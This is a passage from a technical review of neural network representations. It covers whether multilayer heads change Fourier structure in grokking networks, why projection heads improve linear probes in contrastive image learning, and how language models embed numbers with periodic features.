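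The probe may well have been trained inadequately, because some linearly separable arrangements are hard to learn. When the answers lie on a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the probe would need very large weights to give it a high probability. Saurez and colleagues don't report how long they trained the probe. It worked in other runs, so a simple mistake is unlikely, but those runs may have had several frequencies, which make the answer much easier to read.

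The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the multilayer head caused the loss of Fourier structure. It has no matched runs with a linear head, so there is no way to tell how many of the same transformers would have lacked Fourier structure anyway. The paper also does not report the number of seeds, the share of pairs used for training, the size of the head or the weight decay.

Other experiments suggest that some would have. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) trained one-layer transformers with linear heads on multiplication modulo 113 and found the Fourier mechanism in only about 80 per cent of seeds. Circular embeddings were also uncommon among the deeper transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained. Both studies used different tasks or sizes from the division experiment, so neither gives the missing baseline, but variation between seeds clearly doesn't require a multilayer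 head.

The perfect match between Fourier structure and probe success is also hard to weigh without knowing the number of seeds. If two of five seeds had Fourier structure and two had successful probes, they would be the same two by chance one time in ten. Probe success in the runs with Fourier structure is unsurprising, because a linear probe can easily read a hidden state that contains the answer on a few circles, whatever head the network has. It is more interesting that the probe failed whenever Fourier structure was absent, but this could have another cause, such as some runs having got further through grokking than others. An accuracy of 95 per cent is compatible with that explanation, since Nguyen's network reached 100 per cent on held-out pairs.

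### Was the solution really non-Fourier?

Saurez and colleagues describe the runs with failed probes as non-Fourier solutions. Whether that is right depends on how they looked for Fourier structure. A network that divides by rotating a circle must place the numbers around it in discrete-logarithm order, and a Fourier analysis that takes them in their usual order would miss the circle.

Nguyen's results show how large the difference can be. Furuta and colleagues had found that multiplication used all frequencies about equally. Nguyen computed the spectrum of a multiplication network in both orders:

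| Measure | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies above five times the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. The same network appears to use four frequencies in logarithm order and to have no preferred frequency in the other order. Nguyen found similarly sparse spectra in logarithm order for ten primes from 59 to 113.

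Saurez and colleagues don't say which order they used. They found Fourier structure in some runs, which suggests the order was suitable. But they may have recognised those runs from the PCA plots, where a circle is visible in any order.

PCA can also miss circles, because it can mix several circles of similar size. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared PCA with a Fourier transform on the embeddings of a network that had learned modular addition. The Fourier transform revealed clean circles, which PCA only loosely approximated.

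Even if the embeddings contain no circles, circles could still form later in the network. Furuta and colleagues found that transformers can grok elementary modular arithmetic with embeddings frozen at random values. Ding and colleagues also froze random embeddings and trained only the layers above them, in networks that added modulo 59. Test loss was sharply lower once the embeddings had more than 59 dimensions, which is enough for a linear map to extract perfect circles.

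The network could therefore be using a Fourier algorithm that finishes inside the head, even though the probe fails and the embeddings are scattered. The encoder could supply sines and cosines for each of the two inputs, and the head could multiply them, so the answer would not be linearly decodable at h. To rule this out, researchers would have to look for Fourier features of each input in the hidden state and inside the head, then remove any they find and see whether accuracy falls.

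The theorem and the account of Jiang and colleagues don't help to choose between these explanations, because both concern linear heads. Both are therefore compatible with runs that use a multilayer head, whether or not Fourier structure appears beneath it.

### Earlier networks with multilayer decoders

Several earlier studies of grokking used networks in which a multilayer decoder reads the embeddings almost directly. If we count the whole decoder as the head, these networks show what happens to embeddings when the head is not linear.

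Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, gave each number i a trainable vector E_i and computed the answer for a and b as Dec(E_a + E_b), where Dec is a trainable MLP. The vector addition was built in, but the embeddings became ordered during training. In two-dimensional examples with 11 numbers, they formed parallelograms for ordinary addition and a circle for modular addition.

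For ordinary addition, the order in the embeddings explains how the network generalises. If the embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 from a training example must also give 14 for 5 + 9. Liu and colleagues prove a converse for an idealised injective decoder, which never gives two different inputs the same output. If such a decoder fits all the training pairs exactly, any two of those pairs with the same sum must have the same total vector. With enough training pairs, the embeddings must be evenly spaced along a line.

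An injective decoder cannot work for modular addition. With one, the same reasoning would make every step from E_k to E_{k+1} equal. Since p steps lead back to the start, each step would be zero, and all the numbers would share one embedding. A decoder for embeddings on a circle must therefore map many different vectors to the same answer, as the MLP in the pizza algorithm does.

The argument about averages showed that no two answers are linearly separable in E_a + E_b, whatever the embeddings are. So although the toy model has Fourier structure beneath its decoder, no linear probe can fully recover the answer there. The match that Saurez and colleagues observed between Fourier structure and linear decodability therefore cannot hold for multilayer heads in general.

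Liu and colleagues also came close to making the warping argument when they pointed out that embeddings might form parallelograms under a distance defined by the decoder, even if they form none under ordinary distance. If a decoder treats all points in one slice of the circle alike, the distances within that slice are effectively small.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, examined why embeddings would become ordered if a flexible decoder doesn't need them to. Their decoder had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and again received the sum of two embeddings, this time for ordinary addition. In one analysis, they fixed the embeddings at various points between an evenly spaced line and random values, and trained only the decoder. The training loss depended weakly on how disordered the embeddings were, while the test loss depended on it strongly. So the decoder could fit the training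 pairs with almost any embeddings, but order was important for new pairs.

Ordered embeddings also give the decoder fewer distinct inputs to handle. With ten numbers, evenly spaced embeddings produce 19 different sums, whereas random ones produce 55, one for each unordered pair. The *Omnigrok* analysis found that a decoder needs larger weights for disordered embeddings, so weight decay favours order. This may be how training produces structure that the head doesn't require.

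The relative learning speeds of the encoder and the head also matter. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, a decoder that learned quickly while the embeddings changed slowly tended to memorise the training pairs. A powerful head can therefore remove the pressure on the encoder to become ordered. But memorisation alone cannot explain the division experiment, because that network got about 95 per cent of validation pairs right.

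Order might be useful in all these toy models because they add the two embeddings by design. Ding and colleagues instead concatenated the embeddings and passed them to an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Three to five circles still survived training. The network could not add modulo 59 with only one of its circles. Its loss was still high with two and close to zero with three. No two answers are linearly separable in this input either, so a linear head's need to read the answer from these circles cannot explain why they are there.

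The same study gives a reason to expect differences between seeds. Random initial embeddings contain all frequencies, and the stronger ones are more likely to survive. Across ten initial embeddings with 50 runs each, a frequency's initial strength correlated with its survival rate at 0.85. Larger embeddings also kept more circles. Any comparison of heads therefore needs to control for the initial embeddings and their width.

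Unlike these networks, the one that Saurez and colleagues trained has two transformer layers before the head. Those layers could combine the two inputs, and in some runs they evidently did. The earlier studies show only that a multilayer decoder doesn't by itself prevent circles from forming.

Multilayer heads are also used outside arithmetic. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, is trained to fill in masked words. Its head for this task applies a fully connected layer, a nonlinear function and a normalisation before the vocabulary matrix. If the hidden state beneath that head has linear structure, something other than a direct requirement of the vocabulary matrix would have to explain it.

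### A controlled comparison of heads

To find out what the head changes, researchers could train the same transformer on modular division with three kinds of head:

- a single matrix, as in a standard transformer;
- two matrices with no nonlinear function between them, which together are still linear but add a layer to train;
- two-layer heads with ReLU neurons, in several widths.

The middle option separates the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of an extra layer. Each head should start from the same set of initial encoders and use the same training pairs and optimiser. Such details take little space to report. For example, the method section of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), a study of MLPs that add modulo 97, lists 256 neurons, a split of the 9,409 pairs into 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for validation, and the AdamW optimiser with a learning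 rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If 80 per cent of runs with a linear head developed Fourier structure and only 40 per cent with a multilayer head did, about 25 runs with each head would give a good chance of detecting the difference. If 60 per cent of runs with a multilayer head did, it would take about 80 runs with each.

Every network should reach the same held-out accuracy before the hidden states are compared. A linear probe at h should then be trained until it stops improving. The runs with a linear head provide a check on the probe, because a good one should match the head's accuracy. If the linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe would show whether h lacks the information or holds it in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, used two-layer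 probes with 64 hidden neurons alongside its main probes in this way.

The same study describes a circular probe, which tests for circles more directly than PCA. The probe learns a linear map from the embeddings to a plane and classifies each number by its direction from the centre. A linear map can make circles even from random embeddings, so only results on numbers left out of the probe's training would count as evidence. The Fourier analysis should order the numbers by logarithm, leave out zero, and cover the embeddings, the hidden state and the inside of the head.

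If linear heads cause Fourier structure, it should be common with both kinds of linear head and rarer with the nonlinear ones. If weight decay and the task cause it, it should be about equally common with all of them, even if the answer often can't be decoded at h when the head is multilayer. If Fourier structure becomes less common as the head gets wider, that would suggest that the head is doing computation the encoder would otherwise do.

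Starting both arms of an experiment from the same trained network could avoid most of the variation between seeds. Researchers would take a network on which a linear probe fails, replace its multilayer head with a linear one and continue training the whole network. In a copy of the same network, they would replace the head with a new multilayer one, to control for the disruption. The first network can regain its accuracy only if the answer becomes linearly decodable. If Fourier features also appeared in that network but not in the copy, that would be direct evidence that the linear head caused training to produce them.

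## Projection heads: when a nonlinear head makes the layer beneath more decodable

In the division experiment, a linear probe on the hidden state beneath a multilayer head failed in some runs. Image models trained without labels seem to show the reverse. Training them with a two-layer head, which researchers then discard, makes linear probes on the layer beneath it much more accurate.

### Contrastive learning

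*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method for training an encoder on unlabelled images. It makes two altered copies of each image by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring it. Given one copy, the network has to pick out the other from a large batch.

The encoder turns a copy into a hidden state h, and a projection head turns h into a vector z = W₂ σ(W₁h), where σ is ReLU. For two copies i and j of one image, the loss is

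−log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ)],

where s_ik is the cosine similarity between z_i and z_k, and τ is a constant. With 4,096 images in a batch, each copy has one partner and 8,190 wrong candidates. This is the cross-entropy of a classifier with 8,191 classes, in which the other copies' vectors, scaled to length 1, serve as the rows of W. The vector z therefore always faces a linear readout, and the projection head sits between that readout and h.

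After training, Chen and colleagues discarded the head, froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on h to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier was about 3 percentage points more accurate when the network had trained with a two-layer head than with a linear one, and more than 10 points more accurate than with no head. In the network with the two-layer head, a linear classifier trained on h was also more than 10 points more accurate than one trained on z.

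The gap between h and z is the less surprising result, because the head computes z from h and cannot add information. Only the comparison with networks trained with no head or a linear head shows that the two-layer head improves h itself.

### What the head removes

A low loss requires z to be nearly the same for both copies of an image, even if their colours or orientations differ, but a later task may need information about colour or orientation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the head removes this information, which lets the encoder keep it.

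To test this, they trained small MLPs to identify, from either h or z, the transformation applied to an image. Both vectors had 2,048 dimensions. The table gives the MLPs' accuracy in per cent.

| What the MLP predicts | Chance | From h | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Rotation (four angles) | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
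| Original or edge-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

The head removed almost all the information about rotation that an MLP could use. Because the probes were nonlinear, the low scores for z are stronger evidence of lost information than low scores from a linear probe would be. For the same reason, the high scores for h don't show that rotation is linearly decodable there.

In *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning*, Appalaraju, Zhu and colleagues (2020) added a network without a head to the comparison. They reconstructed images from the vectors produced by MoCo v2, a related contrastive method. Reconstructions from h, the vector beneath the head, kept most of the colour, shape, location and orientation. Those from z, or from the hidden state of the network without a head, kept only the most distinctive features. These few pictures are weak evidence that a head changes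 what the encoder keeps.

A head might also leave information in z in a form that linear probes can't decode. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, used linear and MLP probes on a small SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 52.3 per cent on h to 37.6 per cent on z, and the MLP probe's fell from 55.5 to 43.6 per cent. The MLP probe's drop was about four fifths of the linear probe's, so most of the missing information was inaccessible to both.

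Chaudhry also found that z varied about 22 times less than h under image rotation, measured by squared distance. Much of that difference comes from z's smaller overall scale. In unsquared distance, rotated versions of an image were 4.8 times closer together in z than in h, but classes were also 3.9 times closer together. Relative to the distances between classes, the head compressed rotations by a factor of only 1.2, and this ratio varied widely between images.

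### Dimensional collapse

Another explanation involves dimensional collapse, in which hidden states vary appreciably in only a few of the available dimensions. This limits what a linear probe can separate. Dimensional collapse differs from neural collapse, in which the hidden states of each class shrink towards one point.

Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, measured the ranks of h and z. The rank of h and the accuracy of linear probes were both lowest without a head, higher with a linear head and highest with a two-layer head. Gupta and colleagues emphasise the difference between the ranks of h and z, which was 0 without a head, 1,173 with a linear head and 1,307 with a two-layer head.

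That difference gives little information beyond the rank of h. Without a head, h and z are the same vector, so the difference is always 0. The heads in their SimCLR networks output only 128 numbers, so the rank of z could not exceed 128 however the network was trained.

Their analysis of linear heads is more informative. A linear head z = Ah ignores any part of h that A maps to zero. With A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, the hidden state splits into

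h_r = A⁺Ah and h_n = h − h_r,

where the head reads h_r and ignores h_n. A linear probe on h_n alone was more accurate than one on z for every dataset except ImageNet, where it still did far better than chance. The encoder therefore keeps useful information where the loss can't see it. Part of the advantage over z may simply come from size, since h_n can span 1,920 dimensions when z has 128.

More recent measurements complicate the comparison with networks that have no head. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found that rank drops mainly in whichever layer feeds the loss. Without a projection head, the encoder's last layer showed clear dimensional collapse, but the layer before it had almost the same variance spectrum as in a network with a head. They conclude that the encoder's last layer then acts as a makeshift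 projection head.

Some of SimCLR's gain of more than 10 points may therefore come from where researchers attach the probe. They probe the layer used to compute the loss when there is no head, but a layer further back when there is a two-layer head. A fairer comparison would also probe an earlier layer of the network without a head. The similar spectra suggest that this would reduce the gain, but layers with the same spectrum can differ in what a probe can decode from them.

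Loss of rank in the head can't be a general explanation either. Chaudhry examined public models trained with several methods, including VICReg, whose loss penalises correlations between the coordinates of z. With VICReg, the head increased the number of dimensions.

### Progressive feature weighting

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, explain how a head can protect the layer beneath even when neither layer has lost any rank. Consider a network with two linear layers, W₁ as the encoder and W₂ as the head. If the initial weights satisfy

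W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂,

gradient descent with very small steps preserves this equality. The two layers then have the same singular values, and those of the whole network are their squares. A feature with weight γ in h has weight γ² in z.

Suppose two features are equally strong, and the random alterations leave the first intact but scramble the second three times out of four. Without added noise, Xue and colleagues' formula gives the features weights of 1 and 0.25 in the head's output, z, and more equal weights of 1 and 0.5 in the layer beneath the head, h.

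In this linear example, a linear probe can decode both features from either layer, because it can compensate for a small weight with a larger one of its own. The layers differ in how many labelled examples the probe needs. Higher accuracy in a linear evaluation can therefore mean that a property is easier to learn from limited data, even if a perfect probe could decode it from either layer.

With nonlinear layers, a feature can disappear from the head's output z and remain in the encoder's output h. Xue and colleagues show this with an activation function that outputs zero for any signal below a threshold. When the alterations completely scramble a feature, training reduces its signal in the head towards that threshold. The gradient then vanishes, so training doesn't remove the feature from the encoder as well. In this model, the feature that remains in h comes from the initial weights, and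 keeping it never lowers the loss.

Weight decay would eventually erase such a remnant. Xue and colleagues tested this by pasting handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 images and sometimes removing the digit from one of the two copies. The more often they removed it, the more h outperformed z at recognising digits. Strong weight decay eliminated this advantage and could reverse it.

### Heads that never learn

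If the head has to learn what to remove, a frozen random head should not help. Appalaraju and colleagues tested one with MoCo v2 on ImageNet, and Gupta and colleagues tested one with SimCLR on three smaller datasets. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on h, in per cent.

| Method and dataset | No head | Fixed random head | Trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ImageNet | 59.2 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
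| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| SimCLR, TinyImageNet | 35.0 | 46.4 | 50.6 |

The random heads provided between 64 and 88 per cent of the gain, so most of the benefit in these experiments didn't depend on the head learning anything. The head could still be absorbing invariance, because the encoder can adapt to a fixed head. A linear head from 2,048 dimensions to 128 discards at least 1,920 directions, whatever its weights, and the encoder can keep information about colour or orientation in those directions without affecting the loss.

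Xue and colleagues designed a fixed head that divides the second coordinate of h by a constant κ, the third by κ², and so on. On the pasted digits, this head and a trained one both reached 97.3 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent without a head. They conclude that unequal weighting accounts for all or most of what projection heads achieve. Two of their other tests don't support such a strong claim. When they trained on broad categories and tested finer ones, the fixed head gave 59 per cent of the trained head's gain with a contrastive loss that uses labels, and only about a third with ordinary supervised training.

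### Why a nonlinear head does better than a linear one

Random heads, ignored directions and unequal weighting can all explain why a linear head helps, but they don't explain why a two-layer head gave SimCLR another 3 points.

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, studied 169 pretrained image models. They separated the errors a linear probe makes because it has too few labelled examples from the errors it makes even on its own training examples. They then subtracted the training error of a supervised network with the same architecture from the probe's training error, and called the result usability error. This is a closer measure of linear decodability than ordinary test accuracy.

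In otherwise identical models, MLP heads reduced usability error, and larger heads reduced it further. Heads also increased the effective dimensionality of h, as the dimensional collapse account predicts. But nonlinear heads didn't increase it more than linear heads did, so dimensional collapse doesn't explain the additional benefit of nonlinear heads. Gupta and colleagues did find a higher rank with a two-layer head, but in far fewer models.

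Chaudhry proposes a geometric reason why a nonlinear head makes the layer beneath it more decodable. Suppose recolouring an image moves its hidden state h by a small vector v. The head ignores this change if Jv = 0, where J is the matrix of the head's derivatives at h. For a linear head, J is the same everywhere, so the head ignores the same directions for every image. A nonlinear head can ignore one direction for a cat and another for a lorry, which leaves the encoder freer to arrange its features. In Chaudhry's experiments, deeper heads were better at compressing such changes. That fits the proposal but doesn't show that this flexibility makes the probes more accurate.

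Why a projection head helps was still an open question in 2026. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) lists specialisation in invariance, dimensional collapse and the filtering of information irrelevant to the loss as separate findings about the head. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) develops the filtering account. This account overlaps with the invariance one, because information scrambled by the alterations doesn't help match altered copies of the same input.

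### Projection heads in supervised training

Papers disagree about whether a projection head helps when the training images have labels. Appalaraju and colleagues write that it is often ineffective in that setting, but they don't test this themselves. *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* (2021) argues that it can help. Its method adds an MLP between the encoder and the classifier during training, then transfers only the encoder to new tasks.

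Both claims can be true if they concern different labels. Xue and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 using only 20 broad categories, then trained linear probes for those categories and for the 100 finer classes within them. For the broad categories, probes beneath the head and on its output were about equally accurate, at 53.1 and 53.2 per cent. For the finer classes, probes scored 33.7 per cent beneath the head and 29.7 per cent on its output. Probes on a network without a head scored 31.4 per cent on the finer classes, so adding a head raised accuracy in the layer beneath it by 2.3 points.

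Neural collapse would produce this pattern because it erases the differences between the finer classes within a broad category. A layer further from the loss may be less affected.

The distinction between old and new labels doesn't explain every result. *Supervised* contrastive learning trains a network to give images of the same class similar representations. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that removing the head from such networks lowered accuracy on the training classes by more than 2 points on three of four datasets. The paper suggests this is because the head reduces 2,048 dimensions to 128, closer to the 99 that a simplex of 100 classes needs. That can't explain the drop on full ImageNet, one of the three datasets, because a simplex of its 1,000 classes needs 999 dimensions.

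### Why modular division points the other way

In the division experiment, the probe tested for the answer the network was trained to produce. A multilayer head can compute that answer, so the encoder may leave it in a nonlinear form. The SimCLR probes tested for properties that were never the training target, and the loss penalised z for encoding some of them, such as colour. Because the head can remove these properties, the encoder may retain them. Image classes fall in between, because telling images apart requires some of the same features as recognising classes, but the loss also pushes apart the representations of two different cats.

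The example of agreeing signs shows how one head can have both effects. Suppose each image consists of two numbers a and b, each 1 or −1, and the random alteration sometimes flips both signs together. Whether the signs agree never changes, so a contrastive loss favours a z that depends only on the product ab. Three networks could achieve this:

| Head | Hidden state h | Is a linearly decodable from h? | Is agreement? |
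|---|---|---|---|
| None | ab | No | Yes |
| Linear | (a, b, ab) | Yes | Yes |
| Two-layer | (a, b) | Yes | No |

With either kind of head, the encoder can keep *a*, which it could not do if the loss were applied directly to *h*. The encoder must still compute the product if the head is linear, but a two-layer head can compute it instead. The two-layer head would therefore look beneficial under a linear probe for *a* but harmful under a linear probe for agreement.

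The same contrast could appear in modular arithmetic. The probe in the division experiment was trained only to recover the answer, but researchers could also train one to recover the first of the two input numbers. Complete neural collapse beneath a linear head would erase that number, but it could remain linearly decodable beneath a multilayer head, even where the answer is not.

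## Fourier features in the number embeddings of language models

Language models learn about numbers mainly from ordinary text, which rarely calls for modular arithmetic. Their embeddings of number tokens still contain Fourier features, most strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In some models with a linear head, a linear probe cannot recover a number's last digit from its embedding, even though the embeddings have a strong period-10 pattern, which suggests that the model sorts numbers by their last digit.

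### Measuring the pattern and the remainder

*Convergent Evolution* reports separate measurements of the periodic pattern and of linear decodability, for the numbers 0 to 999. Each of these numbers is a single token for Llama 3. With e(n) for the embedding of n and N = 1,000, the Fourier transform at frequency ν is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

The power at ν is the squared length of F_ν. A peak at ν = 1/10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers. The researchers found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

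To measure decodability, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict n mod T, the remainder when T divides n, and tested it on held-out numbers. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect probe.

### Why a strong peak can hide overlapping groups

Suppose we group the numbers by their remainder when divided by T and average the embeddings in each group. The total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) equals N times the variance of these averages. This total power therefore measures how far apart the averages are, but not how widely the embeddings in each group spread around their average.

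The paper's proof uses embeddings that are single numbers. Write n as mT + r, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T numbers before n. Then let

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The constant A sets the distance between the groups' averages, and B sets the spread within each group. The table shows this for the numbers 0 to 7 with T = 2 and A = 1.

| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Power at period 2 | Power at the next frequency | Best linear test |
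|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 2 | 0.006 | 8 of 8 |
| 1.5 | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 |

In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so no threshold separates them. With more groups, a linear classifier can still assign each group only one interval of the line. In the paper's larger example, with T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 5, raising B from 0.03 to 31 reduces the best possible accuracy from 100 to 10.9 per cent, while the power at period 10 stays the same.

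The theorem concerns the peak's absolute height, not its height relative to neighbouring frequencies. In this construction, increasing B also raises the power at those frequencies, and once B exceeds TA, the spectrum dips at period T. Replacing the linear term Bm with a single slow wave avoids this, because the spread within groups then adds power at only one low frequency. The spectrum can therefore have a prominent peak at period T even when the groups are thoroughly mixed.

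The other half of the theorem, that no linear probe can beat chance when there is no power at period T, is too strong. If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at successive corners of the earlier square, with the signs agreeing for the even numbers, then the even and odd numbers have the same average. There is therefore no power at period 2, but a linear test still gets three of the four right. Equal averages rule out only a perfect linear test, though they do leave a logistic-regression probe, the kind used in the experiments, at chance on its training examples, because its loss is lowest when all its weights are zero.

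### The same data with different architectures

The researchers trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Gated DeltaNet and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a memory. The LSTM is the older design, from 1997.

| Model | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
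| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |

The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's. But when numbers were grouped by last digit, the LSTM's ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundred times smaller in the direction that best separates the groups. Residual connections made the within-group variance more even across directions, reducing the ratio of largest to smallest from 8,569 to 1,048.

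The comparison is imperfect because the LSTM had only 232 million parameters and was trained with AdamW, whereas the models in the first two rows of the table were trained with Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule for updating weights). The optimiser doesn't explain the LSTM's failure, because with AdamW the transformer still scored 72.1 at T = 10 and Gated DeltaNet scored 69.7. Muon isn't always better, since Mamba-2, another recurrent network, scored 80.1 with AdamW and 76.7 with Muon.

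The theorem also explains only part of the result. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so some linear classifier can almost certainly fit the last digits of all 1,000 numbers, even with the LSTM's embeddings. The probe failed because what it learned from some numbers did not generalize to others.

The transformer's scores also illustrate the earlier distinction between decoding a class and decoding a property of that class. At T = 10 its κ was 85.4, which means the probe got 87 per cent of last digits right. The last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, so converting the probe's answers into remainders would give at least 87 per cent accuracy. But a linear probe for the remainder itself had a κ of 63.5, or 71 per cent accuracy. This second probe has to group digits such as 2 and 7, just as a linear test for agreeing signs has to group opposite corners of the square.

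### What the training text contributes

The same study altered the training text, or how much of it the model could see at once, while keeping the transformer and the Muon optimiser fixed.

| Change | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
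| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by an independent random draw | about 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change. In the last row, the random draws preserved only how often each number occurred, so that information alone can produce the peaks. The model also had to learn which words and other numbers appear near each number for the last digit to be linearly decodable.

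The researchers then fine-tuned the models from the first and last rows on addition, and the model from the first row learned much faster. The difference may not be due to decodable digits, because the random draws would also have destroyed everything else the model could learn about individual numbers.

Remainders that have little to do with decimal digits were harder to decode. Probes for the remainder modulo 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance in the 300-million-parameter models. In eight public models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, probes for the remainder modulo 2, 5 or 10 were all nearly perfect, but only DeepSeek-V3 had a high score for modulo 7, at 84.4.

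### Training on addition alone

The way a tokenizer divides numbers can introduce modular arithmetic into a task that isn't explicitly modular, such as addition. With three digits per token, a nine-digit number takes three tokens. If the last tokens of two numbers are 812 and 300, they add up to 1,112, so the last token of the answer is 112, and 1 is carried to the token before it. Each output token is therefore the sum of the corresponding input tokens and any carry, modulo 1,000, and its last digit depends only on the last digits of those input tokens and the carry.

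Transformers trained from scratch on such sums, with up to nine digits, developed clear peaks, and probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with either optimiser. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, so that nothing wrapped around, the probes stayed near chance, and the frequencies of any peaks varied with the optimiser and the random seed. One of these models, trained with AdamW, still learned to solve held-out sums.

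Another experiment used numbers of up to six digits with two different tokenizers. Three-digit tokens led to the peaks and accurate probes, while six-digit tokens led to neither. This comparison keeps the length of the numbers fixed, but it also increases the number tokens in the vocabulary from a thousand to as many as a million, so the model sees each one far less often.

Six-digit addition in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 decodable, while in base 16 all probes stayed at chance. The researchers argue that this is because addition modulo 10 or 15 splits into two independent smaller problems, but addition modulo 16 doesn't. That can't be the full explanation, because in base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether its inputs are odd or even.

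### Circles from word co-occurrence

A theory of word embeddings explains how periodic structure can come from text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, consider methods such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These methods approximately factorise a table with the entries

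M_ij ≈ log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i is the probability of word i. The main directions of variation in the embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Suppose that for the twelve months, M_ij depends only on the number of months between i and j, so M_ij = C(i − j). Applying M to a wave then returns the same wave, multiplied by a constant:

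Σ_j C(i − j) cos(ωj) = λ cos(ωi), with λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(ωd).

The same holds for sines, so the eigenvectors are Fourier features. If months co-occur less often the further apart they are, the slowest wave typically has the largest λ. The two strongest directions are then a cosine and a sine with a period of one year, and together they place the months on a circle. Years of history don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings and in the hidden states of large language models.

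Real text follows the symmetry only approximately. Exact symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair equal, but for months in 17 million words of Wikipedia, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the half-yearly pair. Occurrences of "may" also had to be filtered for the month, and only about 16 per cent passed.

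When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the table, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Words unrelated to the seasons could not restore the circle.

The theory also predicts that a linear probe can decode a position along the cycle. The probe approximates the position by adding up the waves, as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. When the probe uses only the r strongest directions, its squared error falls roughly as 1/r.

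These experiments cover time and geography, not the number tokens from 0 to 999. If the co-occurrence of numbers simply declined with distance, it would favour slow waves. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 would need some other source, such as numbers ten apart co-occurring unusually often. Co-occurrence isn't necessary for these peaks, since numbers drawn at random with the right overall frequencies also produce them. The co-occurrence explanation does fit the other finding from *Convergent Evolution*, that restricting co-occurrence makes the last digit harder to decode.

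### Size and exact value

A number's size is also linearly decodable, but only approximately. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave addition problems to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B, using numbers of two to ten digits. They used linear regression on the hidden states to predict the logarithm of each number. At every layer, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1 per cent of the number itself. Two-layer MLP probes did no better.

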